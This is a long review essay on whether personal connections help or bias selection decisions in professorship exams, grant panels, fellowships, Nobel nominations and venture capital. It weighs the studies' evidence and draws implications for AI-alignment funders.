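Comparing success rates can't show whether personal connections improve a committee's choices. Suppose a committee promotes 20 per cent of the candidates its members know and 10 per cent of the strangers. The members may be favouring their friends, which makes their choices worse, or they may know good things about them that a CV leaves out, which makes their choices better. Their acquaintances may also just be better researchers, since successful people meet more professors. A convincing study needs connections that arise by chance, and a way to tell favouritism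 from private knowledge.

### A lottery for examiners

From 2002 to 2006, anyone in Spain who wanted to become an associate or full professor had to pass a national exam in their discipline, with about ten candidates for each place. Ministry officials picked the seven examiners by drawing balls from a drum. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) used this lottery to measure how much a connection to an examiner affected a candidate's chances. The figures below come from their 2012 working paper of the same name, which covers 967 exams and 31,750 applications.

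In a discipline with 70 eligible examiners, two candidates might each have a former supervisor in the pool, and each supervisor has a one in ten chance of a seat. If only one supervisor gets a seat, that supervisor's candidate is connected by luck alone. Over thousands of such cases, connected and unconnected candidates should be equally good on average, so any difference in their success comes from the connection.

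Conflict-of-interest rules hardly interfered. The lottery assigned 832 professors to examine their own PhD students, and only 22 stepped down.

The table shows how each type of connection changed a candidate's chance of promotion, which averaged 11 per cent. It also compares the research of successful candidates over the next five years, using a score that combines publications, citations, thesis committees and age. A *weak tie* here means that the examiner had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, or that the two had met through someone else's thesis committee.

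| Connection on the committee | Change in chance of promotion | Later research, new associate professors | Later research, new full professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or co-author | +8.8 points | −0.16 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Someone from the same university | +4.0 points | −0.11 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Weak tie | +2.1 points | +0.25 SD | +0.01 SD |

Having a supervisor or co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chances by more than three-quarters. A candidate who was one standard deviation above average on publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees gained only about 7 points from all four together.

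Associate professors who had passed with a supervisor, co-author or colleague on the committee went on to do weaker research than others who passed. Those who had passed with a weak tie on the committee, such as someone who had examined their thesis, did better. Such an examiner seems to have known something useful about the candidate and to have had little reason to do her a favour. Among full professors, none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. These candidates already had long records, so an acquaintance probably had less to add.

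The examiners may have cared about qualities the research score doesn't measure, such as teaching or helping colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept this but doubt it could explain such a large advantage, because eligible examiners said in a survey that publications mattered most. Supervisors may also have judged candidates slightly better than the table suggests. People who passed with their supervisor on the committee had clearly weaker records at the time of the exam, by 0.19 standard deviations. Five years later the gap was 0.07, which could be chance. Perhaps some supervisors had seen promise that the record didn't show, though the estimates are too rough to be sure.

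In disciplines of median size or smaller, candidates had more connections on their committees, and having a supervisor or co-author there added 10.6 points, against 6.2 in larger disciplines. A typical Spanish discipline had around 150 eligible examiners, and alignment probably has no more people than that who are senior enough to judge others. In law, where candidates had hardly any publications in indexed journals, a supervisor or co-author added 21 points and publications made no detectable difference. Connections mattered most where examiners had the least agreed evidence of quality, and newcomers to alignment often have little such evidence to show.

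### Telling knowledge from favours

Comparing people's later research assumes that promotion helps connected people's research as much as everyone else's, but a new professor with powerful friends might get better students or more committee work. *Promotion through Connections* (Bramoullé and Huremović, 2017) reanalysed the Spanish exams using only what was on record when the committees decided.

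Their method relies on the fact that private knowledge can help or hurt a candidate. An examiner who knows a candidate may have heard about her brilliant unfinished paper, or that her co-authors did most of the work. The committee's decisions about people it knows will therefore follow the CV less closely. Favouritism instead lowers the bar for every connected candidate.

Let *x* be the strength of a candidate's visible record and *a* the bar for promotion. A stranger passes with probability Φ(*x* − *a*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. A connected candidate passes with probability

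Φ((*x* + *B* − *a*) / *σ*),

where *B* is the size of the favour and *σ* is greater than 1 if the committee has private knowledge. For associate professors, Bramoullé and Huremović estimated *B* at 0.21 and *σ* at about 1.28. The table applies those estimates to two candidates, leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Visible record | Stranger | Knowledge only | Favour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
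| 1.5 below the bar | 7% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.5 above the bar | 69% | 65% | 76% | 71% |

A connected judge's knowledge helps the weaker candidate, who would almost certainly have failed on her record and so has little to lose from bad news. It slightly hurts the stronger one, who has more to lose, whereas a favour helps both. The model can therefore estimate how much each affected decisions by comparing connected and unconnected candidates across the range of records.

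On average, a connection nearly doubled a candidate's chances of becoming an associate professor, and knowledge accounted for 63 per cent of the gain. For candidates for full professor, the gain was almost as large, but favours accounted for 71 per cent of it.

These percentages depend on how the model counts connections. When Bramoullé and Huremović separated strong ties from weak ones, favours outweighed knowledge for strong ties even among associate candidates. That is hard to reconcile with the 63 per cent figure, since about four times as many associate candidates had a strong tie as had a weak one. The contrast between strong and weak ties is more reliable, because the later research of the people promoted is consistent with it.

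### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

Panels of scientists judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied what happens when a reviewer works in the applicant's area. She counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's research, so these connections mostly reflect knowledge of the work, and the reviewer may not know the applicant at all.

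Applicants whom many reviewers cite are probably better scientists, so Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. NIH panels have permanent and temporary members, and the applicants she compared differed in how many of the reviewers who cited them were permanent. Li reports in her appendix that these applicants were of similar quality. If permanent members have more say in the panel's decision, the applicants differ mainly in how much influence the reviewers who cited them have.

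Her method also needs a measure of how good each application was. In an invented example, a panel funds 10 per cent of weak applications and 20 per cent of strong ones when no permanent member works in the area. When one does, the rates rise to 14 and 32 per cent. The higher rate for weak applications is a sign of bias, but the gap between strong and weak has also grown from 10 points to 18, so the panel is better at telling them apart.

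Li found that NIH reviewers favoured projects in their own area but were also better informed about them. Li concluded that the benefits of their expertise were at least as large as the harm from their bias. Using only impartial reviewers might therefore lead the NIH to fund worse research.

That conclusion covers only the quality of what the NIH funds, and bias has other harmful effects. Li told the American Economic Association that a "clubby" field may put off a student from a minority or a rural college before she enters it. Studies of applications miss such students because they never apply. Li also told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that a researcher who expects the panel to be against her has less reason to work hard on her research or her application.

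### Who should have a vote

In Spain, barring supervisors, co-authors and colleagues from judging candidates would probably have improved the choice of associate professors, while barring people with weak ties would have made it worse. At the NIH, barring reviewers who work in the applicant's area would have been a mistake, or at best made no difference.

Closeness explains part of the contrast, but the judge's incentives probably matter too. Bramoullé and Huremović cite a study of leading economics and finance journals in which papers by authors connected to the editor tended to receive more citations. Zinovyeva and Bagues note that editors in such studies chose better even when the authors were their department colleagues, a group that Spanish committees over-promoted. An editor who accepts a friend's bad paper harms her own journal, whereas a Spanish examiner who passed a weak friend lost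 almost nothing, because the committee broke up afterwards and some university had to employ the friend. Câmara and colleagues' model of referees predicts the same difference.

Former supervisors and co-authors are also the people alignment employers and funders most want to hear from. The examiners in Spain had votes and a referee doesn't, so the Spanish results don't mean that employers and funders should stop asking. A funder can hear what a close colleague knows and leave the decision to others, as SFF did with its recusal rule in 2021. Neither study tested such a rule. It would let the funder use much of what the colleague knows, but a recused colleague can still give slanted answers.

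### How well panels of strangers do

If connected judges leave, people who know only what is in the application make the decision, and they often disagree. Researchers measure agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when all reviewers of a proposal give it the same score, and about 0 when their scores for one proposal are no more alike than scores for different proposals. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. It also quotes a review of the evidence which concluded that peer review is at best a weak predictor of how research turns out.

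Suppose any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3. The average scores of two separate three-person panels would then correlate at 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve and each panel funded its top-scoring tenth of the applications, the second panel would fund only about 36 per cent of those the first had chosen. Panels of ten would raise the correlation to 0.81, but few alignment funders could find ten qualified reviewers for every proposal.

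Panels seem to agree more about what to reject than about what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no better than pairs with less. Some of the agreement on poorer applications is due to chance, since two reviewers who each reject most of what they read will often reject the same application. Still, the low agreement on the best applications is a problem for a funder that hopes to find a few exceptional projects.

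*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the reviewers of a European Union fellowship scheme, usually three to a proposal, even before they met to discuss it. Where reviewers disagree, discussion doesn't reliably help. Earlier studies cited in that paper found that it brought panel members closer together without making the final score more reliable, presumably because another panel would have reached a different conclusion.

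Choosing different reviewers may not help much either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, looking at the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area and how thorough a review the funder required. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, and several other factors were associated with agreement, but most of the effects were small.

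Low agreement among reviewers weakens the case for treating a panel's ranking as the objective standard and a trusted person's opinion as a departure from it. A panel can still be useful, because reviewers may disagree when each has noticed a different strength or flaw, and their average is then better informed than any one reviewer's judgment.

### Connections inside formal review

Formal review doesn't necessarily remove the influence of connections. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) analysed the scores Swedish reviewers gave applicants for postdoctoral fellowships in medicine. Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis in 2008. According to Sandstrom (2011), both studies found that having a "friend" on the committee helped. They worked out how many publications a connection was worth by comparing connected applicants with others who had similar publication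 records.

Both studies counted a connection only if the committee member had declared it and the research council had recorded it. Declaring the connection evidently didn't cancel its effect. That is a warning for Manifund, which relies on disclosure to handle regrantors' conflicts of interest, although it publishes the disclosures and anyone can object.

This method cannot prove that the advantage was nepotism. A committee member may have known that an applicant with an ordinary publication record had excellent work in progress, and an advantage due to that knowledge would look the same as favoritism in the scores. Connections to the committee were also not randomly assigned. The Swedish studies are good evidence that connections affect formal scores, but the Spanish exams are better evidence about why.

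Connections aren't the only source of bias in formal review. Twenty years after Wennerås and Wold, Holst and Hägg (2017) studied peer review in Swedish medicine again and found a bias in favor of European men, which they reported in *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position at Karolinska Institutet*.

### One judge with discretion

A funder can also ask a panel for its opinion and then let one person decide. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government, works this way. The National Academies note that the law lets its programme directors recommend projects at their discretion instead of strictly following reviewers' scores. The directors serve renewable three-year terms.

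Suppose four reviewers give two proposals scores out of five. One proposal gets four 4s, and the other gets three 5s and a 1. Both average 4, so ranking by average score can't separate them. A director can read the comments and decide whether the reviewer who gave the 1 had found a fatal flaw or just disliked an unfamiliar idea.

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses ARPA-E's internal records to compare the directors' choices with those that traditional peer review would have made. The directors tended to fund proposals that the experts disagreed about more, and seemed to prefer ones that reviewers had called creative. These choices did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance.

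This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund unusual projects, but it doesn't show that the directors chose better than the scores would have. Finding no harm from their choices doesn't prove there was none, and a new energy technology may take decades to show results. Goldstein and Kearney also disclose that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded.

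Unlike Manifund's regrantors, ARPA-E's directors see what several experts think before they decide, so their discretion adds to formal review rather than replacing it. The study is about their freedom to depart from an average score, not about whether they know the applicants. A director might use that freedom to back a stranger with an unusual idea. Discretion and personal connections usually go together in alignment, but a funder could have one without the other.

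IFP, a think tank that works on science policy, recommends giving programme officers this kind of power. It also suggests that agencies try "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. SFF lets Recommenders take turns allocating the money, which has much the same effect.

Speed is the other argument for discretion. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, launched Fast Grants in 2020 to fund Covid-19 research. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* describes how the programme moved millions of dollars within days. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) summarises a later survey in which 32 per cent of recipients said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without it. One grant went to SalivaDirect,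 a successful saliva test from Yale, whose own school of public health could not fund it in time.

The recipients were judging the programme that had paid them, and few people will tell a donor that they didn't need the money. A better test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed a grant and count how many did the work anyway. Even accurate answers would be evidence only about the value of quick money in an emergency, not about whether Fast Grants picked better scientists than a slower panel would have.

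## Anonymous nominators in fellowships and prizes

Unlike Fast Grants, MacArthur Fellowships do not accept applications. The fellowship, which journalists call the "genius grant", pays $800,000 over five years to creative people in any field who are citizens or residents of the United States. The foundation confidentially asks people for names and considers only the candidates they propose. Many winners hear nothing until the programme's director phones to say they have won.

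### How MacArthur chooses its fellows

The MacArthur Foundation invites new nominators throughout the year, and each serves for several months. According to its *MacArthur Fellows*, the foundation looks for people who know their field and come across unusually creative people in it. Board members, selectors, past nominators and other experts suggest potential nominators, so insiders influence who gets to nominate.

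The Los Angeles Times' *The MacArthur Selection Process* (1985) described about 100 talent scouts, whom the MacArthur Foundation paid $1,000 a year. The foundation's *Genius Grant Program Leader Spreads Word to Inspire Creativity* later reported several hundred, all volunteers.

A nominator can propose any number of people. For each, the nominator writes a letter of one or two pages and suggests others who could evaluate the nominee independently. A staff member then researches the nominee and collects letters from experts and samples of the nominee's work, such as articles, films or recordings. About 12 selectors from different fields read the file. They can ask for more investigation, postpone the decision until new work appears, or drop the case. Their final recommendations go to the foundation's board.

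Nominators submit about 2,000 nominations a year, and 20 to 30 people win (1 to 1.5 per cent). A nominee's eventual chance may be higher, because the foundation keeps unsuccessful nominations and can reconsider them. The process takes at least nine months and sometimes several years, which would be too slow for much of alignment funding.

### What the foundation's reviews found

The MacArthur Foundation's director of evaluation interviewed 62 people connected with the foundation, including board members, selectors and staff, for a review it published in 2013. The foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program* reports that a notable proportion of them, some on the board, thought the selection process lacked transparency. Its *Five Myths About the MacArthur Genius Grants* answers such complaints by pointing out that the process is on the foundation's website. The website explains the procedure, but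 outsiders can't find out who took part.

Outside consultants carried out the next review, which the MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program* (2024) summarises. They surveyed nominators and got 1,973 replies, a response rate of 29 per cent, so they must have contacted about 6,800 people. Most respondents found the instructions clear and the work reasonable. Those who had declined to take part were mainly too busy or couldn't think of anyone suitable. The six selectors the consultants interviewed thought the process was fair, and the consultants recommended no major changes.

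The participants' satisfaction is reassuring, but they made the choices themselves. Neither review followed nominees who lost, and according to the 2013 review, no suitable comparison group existed. Finalists whom the selectors narrowly turned down would make a rough one, but the winners' later success would still partly result from winning. In the 2023 survey of fellows, 65 per cent said the award had brought professional opportunities they would not otherwise have had, and 37 per cent had received money from new sources.

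### Where the fellows come from

The MacArthur Foundation publishes more about its winners than about its nominators. This table uses its *MacArthur Fellows by Location at Birth* and *MacArthur Fellows by Location at Time of Award* (both 2014), which cover 1981 to 2013.

| State | Share of US-born fellows born there | Share of US-based fellows living there at the award |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 23% | 22% |
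| California | 8% | 20% |
| Massachusetts | 7% | 12% |
| All three | 38% | 54% |

As of 2024, the same three states still accounted for 52 per cent of all fellows, according to figures from Site Selection, a business magazine.

Nominators who live in New York and Boston might be overlooking people elsewhere, but fellows also move a lot. Time's *Mobility Among Highly Creative People* (2014) reports that 79 per cent of the US-born fellows lived outside their birth state when they won, compared with about 42 per cent of college-educated Americans. Many presumably moved to be near good universities, theatres or laboratories. Moving may also have brought them to nominators' attention, but people outside the foundation can't tell how much that helped because they don't know where the nominators live.

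The data on colleges are just as hard to interpret. The MacArthur Foundation's *Where Fellows Received Undergraduate Degrees* (2015) lists 72 Harvard graduates and 28 Princeton graduates among the first 918 fellows. But Conrad points out in *Does Alma Mater Really Matter?* (2015) that the fellows attended 315 institutions in all, and that a fifth graduated from ones that accept more than half their applicants. Liberal arts colleges, which are mostly small and concentrate on undergraduates, produce under 2 per cent of American graduates but 14 per cent of fellows. Conrad, who led the programme, credits the education they offer. Their graduates may also be more likely to meet people who become nominators.

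### What the Nobel archive shows

The Nobel Prizes also depend on invited nominators, but historians can see the nomination records after 50 years. The Nobel Foundation changed its statutes in 1974 to allow this, according to Physics World's *Nobel population 1901–50*.

Each September the Nobel committees for physics and chemistry ask thousands of professors and other scholars to nominate candidates. Past laureates and members of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences can also submit nominations. Each committee, usually of five members, investigates the candidates with help from outside experts, and the Academy votes in October, according to the Academy's *The nomination and decision process*.

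Gallotti and De Domenico (2019), in *Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection*, studied about 17,000 nominations for the five original Nobel prizes between 1901 and 1965. Both men and women favoured their own sex. Women made only 229 of the 15,668 nominations in which the sex of both nominator and nominee was known. They gave 24 per cent of their nominations to women, while men gave 5 per cent of theirs. If women had made half of the nominations and both sexes had kept nominating women at the same rates, about 15 per cent of all nominations would have gone to women instead of 5 per cent. This may overstate the effect, because the comparison pools prizes in which women were more common with prizes in which they were rare.

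Nominators also preferred their compatriots. In physics, 78 per cent of American nominations over those years were for Americans and 54 per cent of German ones were for Germans, according to Physics Today's *The international aspirations of the Nobel Prize*. A 2026 preprint, *The Geography of Nobel Prize Selection*, finds that nominators chose compatriots 4.85 times as often as expected. The figure ranged from 3.01 in physics to 8.58 in literature, where language limits what nominators can read.

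These figures don't prove national prejudice. Nominators know more about work done nearby, and an American physicist in 1950 who named the best candidate would often have named an American. Nominations during the First World War are harder to explain this way. In 1915 and 1916 every German nomination in physics went to a German, although German scientists presumably still knew their foreign colleagues' work.

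A nominator's standing seems to matter too. Gallotti and De Domenico found that candidates whom a past laureate backed in their first year of nomination were far more likely to win eventually. Other candidates needed 2.75 times as many first-year nominations to do equally well. Gallotti and De Domenico conclude that the committees trusted laureates' opinions more. But laureates may also have picked better candidates, or worked in areas the committees already favoured. There was no lottery like the one for Spanish examiners to separate these explanations.

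Some nominators also judged the candidates they had proposed. Seeman, Amaya and Restrepo (2025), in *How the Nobel Committee for Chemistry Has Shaped the Nobel Prize*, examined 4,325 nominations for the chemistry prize from 1901 to 1970. The two most frequent nominators, Hans von Euler-Chelpin and Theodor Svedberg, both sat on the committee that assessed nominees. Seeman and colleagues conclude that committee members' personal and professional biases heavily influenced the results.

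Restrepo nevertheless told Chemistry World that there is little compelling evidence that nominations have much effect on selection. The chemist Christopher Ingold received 112 nominations and never won. The two claims are compatible, because a committee member who already prefers a candidate will probably both nominate and argue for them, and the selection may depend on the argument rather than the nomination. The committee's secretary, Peter Brzezinski, insists that scientific achievement is the only criterion.

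### How an early advantage lasts

Gallotti and De Domenico also built a simulation to see how long one group could dominate a prize. In one version, people belong to one of two groups, and a nominator backs a newcomer if

0.2 × *merit* + 0.8 × *similarity* ≥ 0.18.

Merit is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Similarity is 1 for someone in the nominator's own group and 0 for anyone else. Nominators therefore back everyone in their own group, but only outsiders with merit of at least 0.9, the top tenth.

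The simulation starts with nominators from only one group. That group's lead in prizes lasts longer when winners automatically become nominators, as Nobel laureates do, and fades faster when the rules favour young nominators. This version assumes extreme favouritism, but Gallotti and De Domenico report the same pattern across a wide range of settings. MacArthur's changing pool of nominators should make such a lead fade faster, although past nominators who suggest new ones may pass on some of their preferences.

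Scientific academies give insiders even more influence, since existing members choose the new ones. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2018) studied elections to China's academies of science and engineering. Candidates who shared a home town with a member of the selection committee were more likely to get in. They gained this advantage at the stage when the committee met in person, and the connected winners were less likely than the others to have published high-impact work. A judge learns little about someone's research from sharing a home town with them, so favouritism is the more likely explanation.

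Members' preferences can also change. *Gender Gaps at the Academies* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2023) compared men and women with similar publications and citations in psychology, mathematics and economics. Women were once less likely than comparable men to be elected to the two main American academies. By the 1990s they were about equally likely, and they have since become more likely. The simulation doesn't capture this kind of change because its nominators' preferences are fixed.

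### Secret from whom

The MacArthur Foundation asks nominators and evaluators not to tell a nominee that anyone has proposed her. If she doesn't know who they are, she can't lobby them or punish an expert for a lukewarm letter. Secrecy also makes favouritism less rewarding, since a nominator who keeps quiet gets no gratitude from the candidate. But a candidate who doesn't know about her file can't correct a mistake in it or point out that a critic is her rival.

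Keeping nominators' names from the public protects them from people seeking favours, which is one of the MacArthur Foundation's stated reasons for doing it. It also hides nominators' conflicts of interest. Anyone can look up which regrantors on Manifund backed people they had mentored, but only MacArthur's staff and selectors could discover that a nominator had proposed five former students. Outsiders also can't check whether a nominator's earlier choices were good.

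In Câmara and colleagues' model, a referee weighs the gain from helping a candidate against the risk to his reputation. Anonymity reduces both. The nominator gets less thanks from the candidate, but the public never learns who proposed a candidate who turns out to be weak. Unless staff keep a record, a nominator who serves for a few months has almost nothing to lose. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous Speculators still have a reason to be careful, because their budgets are at stake.

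Whether to hide nominators' names from the selectors is a separate choice. The MacArthur Foundation says its selectors read the nomination letters, and its published rules don't mention removing names. Hiding the names would prevent a famous nominator from swaying selectors, but selectors also couldn't allow for how freely that nominator gives praise. Staff could solve this by giving selectors the nominator's record without the name. For example, they could say that the nominator has proposed eight people and that outside experts thought highly of six.

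The foundation says that, in its experience, people speak frankly when they know that only staff and selectors will see their comments. This is plausible, but the foundation's experience is not a test of it. The Amravati experiment with shared rankings gives little reason to expect that openness alone would make nominators honest or do much harm.

Confidentiality need not be permanent. The Nobel Prizes seal nomination records for fifty years, which protects nominators for most of their lives but means that evidence of bias comes out too late to change how they behave. A fellowship could release its records after ten years instead. It could also publish yearly totals without naming anyone, such as how many nominators proposed someone from their own institution and how many of those nominees won.

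### Nomination or open application

Closed nomination can reach people who would never apply because they are busy, modest or unaware of the award. It also spares thousands of others from writing applications that would almost certainly fail. But it shuts out anyone whom no nominator knows, however good her work is.

Replacing the nominators each year reduces this problem. Suppose a fellowship picks 20 nominators at random from 200 senior researchers. A well-connected newcomer who knows 30 of the 200 has a 97 per cent chance of knowing at least one nominator, while someone who knows three has a 27 per cent chance. If the fellowship draws a fresh 20 each year, the second person's chance of knowing a nominator within five years rises to 80 per cent. With a permanent panel, it stays at 27 per cent. Rotation doesn't help someone who knows none of the 200.

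Nominators may also fail to think of people they know, as the Malawi experiment showed with qualified women. A fellowship could ask each nominator for one person whose work others have overlooked.

Closed nomination already exists in AI research. AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, funds researchers working on hard problems that must be solved for AI to turn out well for society. According to a 2025 job advert for AI2050, the programme selects fellows by "a closed nominations process, so there is no application". The grants directory Granted AI still described AI2050's early-career fellowship that way in May 2026.

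After four rounds, AI2050 had 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI & Advanced Computing*. The fourth round added 21 early-career researchers and seven senior ones. The average of more than two fellows per institution might mean that nominators keep returning to the same departments, or just that those departments employ many AI researchers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the fellows with all the researchers who could have won.

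Schmidt Science Fellows, a separate programme for young scientists, takes nominations from universities it has chosen for the quality of their doctoral training. The programme's *For Nominating Partners* invites people to ask whether their institution is one of them. This system also favours people at the chosen universities, but a student can at least find out whom to approach, which an early-career AI researcher hoping for an AI2050 award cannot do.

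None of this evidence directly compares closed nomination with open application. An alignment fellowship could do so by taking both nominations and open applications, and hiding from its reviewers which route each candidate took. The number of winners whom nobody had nominated would show how much talent a closed process would have missed. Comparing their later work with that of the nominated winners would show whether the nominators knew something the reviewers could not see.

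## Warm introductions in venture capital

Anyone can email a pitch to a venture capitalist (VC), an investor who buys shares in young companies, whereas a stranger cannot apply to a closed fellowship. But VCs find most of the companies they fund through people they know, and few through emailed pitches from strangers.

VCs face some of the same problems as alignment funders. They often invest before a company has much to show, so they have to judge the founders. A few investments earn most of the profit, and any investment can take years to succeed or fail. But VCs eventually find out what an investment returned, whereas an alignment funder may never get a clear result. This makes venture capital a useful source of evidence on what introductions are worth.

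### Where deals come from

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 VCs at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. The table shows where firms found the deals they closed in the previous year. The last two columns cover firms that invest only in early-stage or only in late-stage companies.

| Source of the deal | All firms | Early-stage | Late-stage |
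|---|---|---|---|
| Professional network | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| Referral from another investor | 20% | 22% | 17% |
| Referral from a company already in the portfolio | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| The firm's own search | 28% | 23% | 42% |
| Approach from the company's managers | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Data analysis | 2% | 1% | 3% |

The first three rows, which all involve contacts, account for about 60 per cent of deals. Some of the firms' own searches probably start with contacts too. In follow-up interviews, many VCs said they cultivated particular entrepreneurs, often people they had worked with on earlier investments.

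The table doesn't show the odds for a founder without an introduction, because it leaves out the pitches that VCs turned down. The average firm considers about 100 companies for each one it funds. If ten of those 100 approached the firm cold, they were funded at the same rate as the rest. If 60 did, about one cold approach in 600 was funded, compared with one in 44 of the others.

The survey also doesn't show that using contacts more makes a firm more successful. Gompers and colleagues compared firms by how many of their companies had reached an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares on the stock market. Firms with high and low IPO rates found their deals in almost the same ways. The more successful firms may have had better contacts, which the survey didn't measure. The median respondent also placed their previous fund in the top quarter, so either the sample leans towards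 successful firms or respondents overrated their funds.

An introduction is only the start of the process. Of 100 companies considered, a typical firm meets the managers of 28, discusses ten among its partners and investigates about five in detail. It calls ten references and spends 118 hours on due diligence for the average deal. Even early-stage firms call eight references and spend 81 hours, far more time than Mowshowitz could give any applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Despite all that checking, 44 per cent of firms said they often made gut decisions.

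### Whether access matters

Founders who know many investors may raise more money because of those contacts, or because people with good companies meet more investors. *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship* (Howell and Nanda, 2024) separates these explanations with data from a Harvard Business School competition, where student teams pitch to a panel of about six judges, roughly half of them VCs. The organisers matched judges to teams by industry and ignored the judges' occupations, so some teams met more VCs than others by chance.

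The sample covers 964 students who competed between 2000 and 2015. This table gives the share who later founded a company with VC funding.

| VCs on the student's panel | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 9% | 11% |
| Three or four | 12% | 9% |
| Five or more | 18% | 12% |

For men, each extra VC on the panel raised the chance by about 2 percentage points, or 17 per cent of the average man's chance. The judges themselves invested in only four cases. Howell and Nanda conclude that the benefit came mostly through the judges' contacts with other investors, although they did not observe the introductions. Extra judges who were entrepreneurs or corporate executives had no detectable effect.

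So access to investors matters even when chance decides who gets it. The effect was no larger for the third of students whose ventures scored highest than for the lowest third, and if anything was slightly smaller. This counts against the idea that introductions mainly help investors discover the best ideas, but it doesn't prove that investors wasted the money. In the Spanish professorship exams, an examiner's private knowledge helped most when a candidate looked likely to fail, and most students in this competition were unlikely to raise venture capital.

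Women had no detectable benefit from meeting more VCs, even though their ventures scored slightly higher on average. Among 172 former competitors who answered a survey, women were 16 to 22 percentage points less likely to say they had contacted a VC judge afterwards. One wrote that she hadn't thought it appropriate. Of the 45 people who contacted a judge, 87 per cent got a reply, and men and women did equally well.

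The survey is small, and Howell and Nanda can't rule out that VCs also made better introductions for men. Male VCs seemed to help the men, but female VCs had no detectable effect on either sex. Still, the results suggest that putting newcomers and funders in the same room isn't enough, because some newcomers won't follow up. An alignment conference could book the follow-up meetings itself.

### How investors answer strangers

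In *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) tested the common assumption that investors ignore cold approaches, particularly from women. They emailed 80,000 pitches for 50 fictitious startups to 28,000 VCs and angels (people who invest their own money), randomly giving each sender a male or female first name and an East Asian or Western European surname.

Investors replied to 6.5 per cent of the emails and showed interest in 4.3 per cent, usually by asking for more information. The most popular tenth of the pitches got replies from 18 per cent of investors. Many of the rejections came from investors who worked in another industry or region, and spam filters probably stopped some emails.

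Female senders got interested replies 4.5 per cent of the time and male senders 4.1 per cent. The rates were 4.4 per cent for Asian names and 4.1 per cent for white ones. These differences are small, but they favour the groups usually thought to face discrimination. Gornall and Strebulaev did not test names associated with Black Americans, partly because they doubted that investors would recognise the names as Black in this setting.

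Asking for more information takes an investor almost no effort, so the experiment can't show who would have received money. Strong startups also don't usually raise funds through cold emails, and investors may judge founders who send them differently from founders they meet through friends. Gornall and Strebulaev recommend that research on bias turn to networks and in-person meetings.

Other studies suggest that this is where women lose ground. On AngelList, a website where startups look for investors, Ewens and Townsend (2020) found that male investors were 42 per cent less likely to share companies led by women. Sharing a company is close to making a referral. Brooks and colleagues (2014) had people watch two pitch videos, one with a male narrator and one with a female narrator, and 68 per cent chose the pitch with the male voice. (Those viewers were not investors.)

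None of these studies compares a cold pitch with the same pitch from a mutual acquaintance. The closest is an AngelList experiment by Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), who varied what investors could see about a startup. Investors responded strongly to information about the founders, but not to information about who was leading the round. Backing from a stranger seems to have had little influence, but the experiment did not measure the effect of backing from a trusted friend.

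The email experiment is mildly encouraging for alignment funders because it shows that investors with plenty of introductions will still answer a stranger whose idea interests them. A funder could run a similar test with real proposals by randomly hiding who recommended the applicant and recording which proposals its staff wanted to discuss.

### Whether ties improve choices

*The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) found that VCs were more likely to invest together if they shared an ethnic background, a school or a former employer. These similarities reduced the chance that the investment would succeed, especially in early-stage deals.

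In the 2012 version of *The Cost of Friendship*, partnerships based on ability, such as when both partners had degrees from top universities, were associated with better results, while those based on shared background were associated with much worse ones. Both versions attribute the worse results mostly to poor decisions after the investment, and the earlier one found that similar partners had not chosen worse companies to begin with.

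Suppose a startup's chief executive is failing, and each of two investors has an 80 per cent chance of noticing. At least one will notice 96 per cent of the time if they think independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if they think alike. Investors who are friends may also be slower to contradict each other.

Repeated partnerships may have a similar drawback. *Getting Tired of Your Friends* links deeper relationships between venture firms to fewer successful sales and IPOs, particularly in markets where investors are rushing to buy.

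Ties between an investor and a founder look more useful. *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of deals involved a founder and an investor from the same university. VCs were more likely to fund founders from their own university and gave them more money, and these companies were more likely to reach an IPO.

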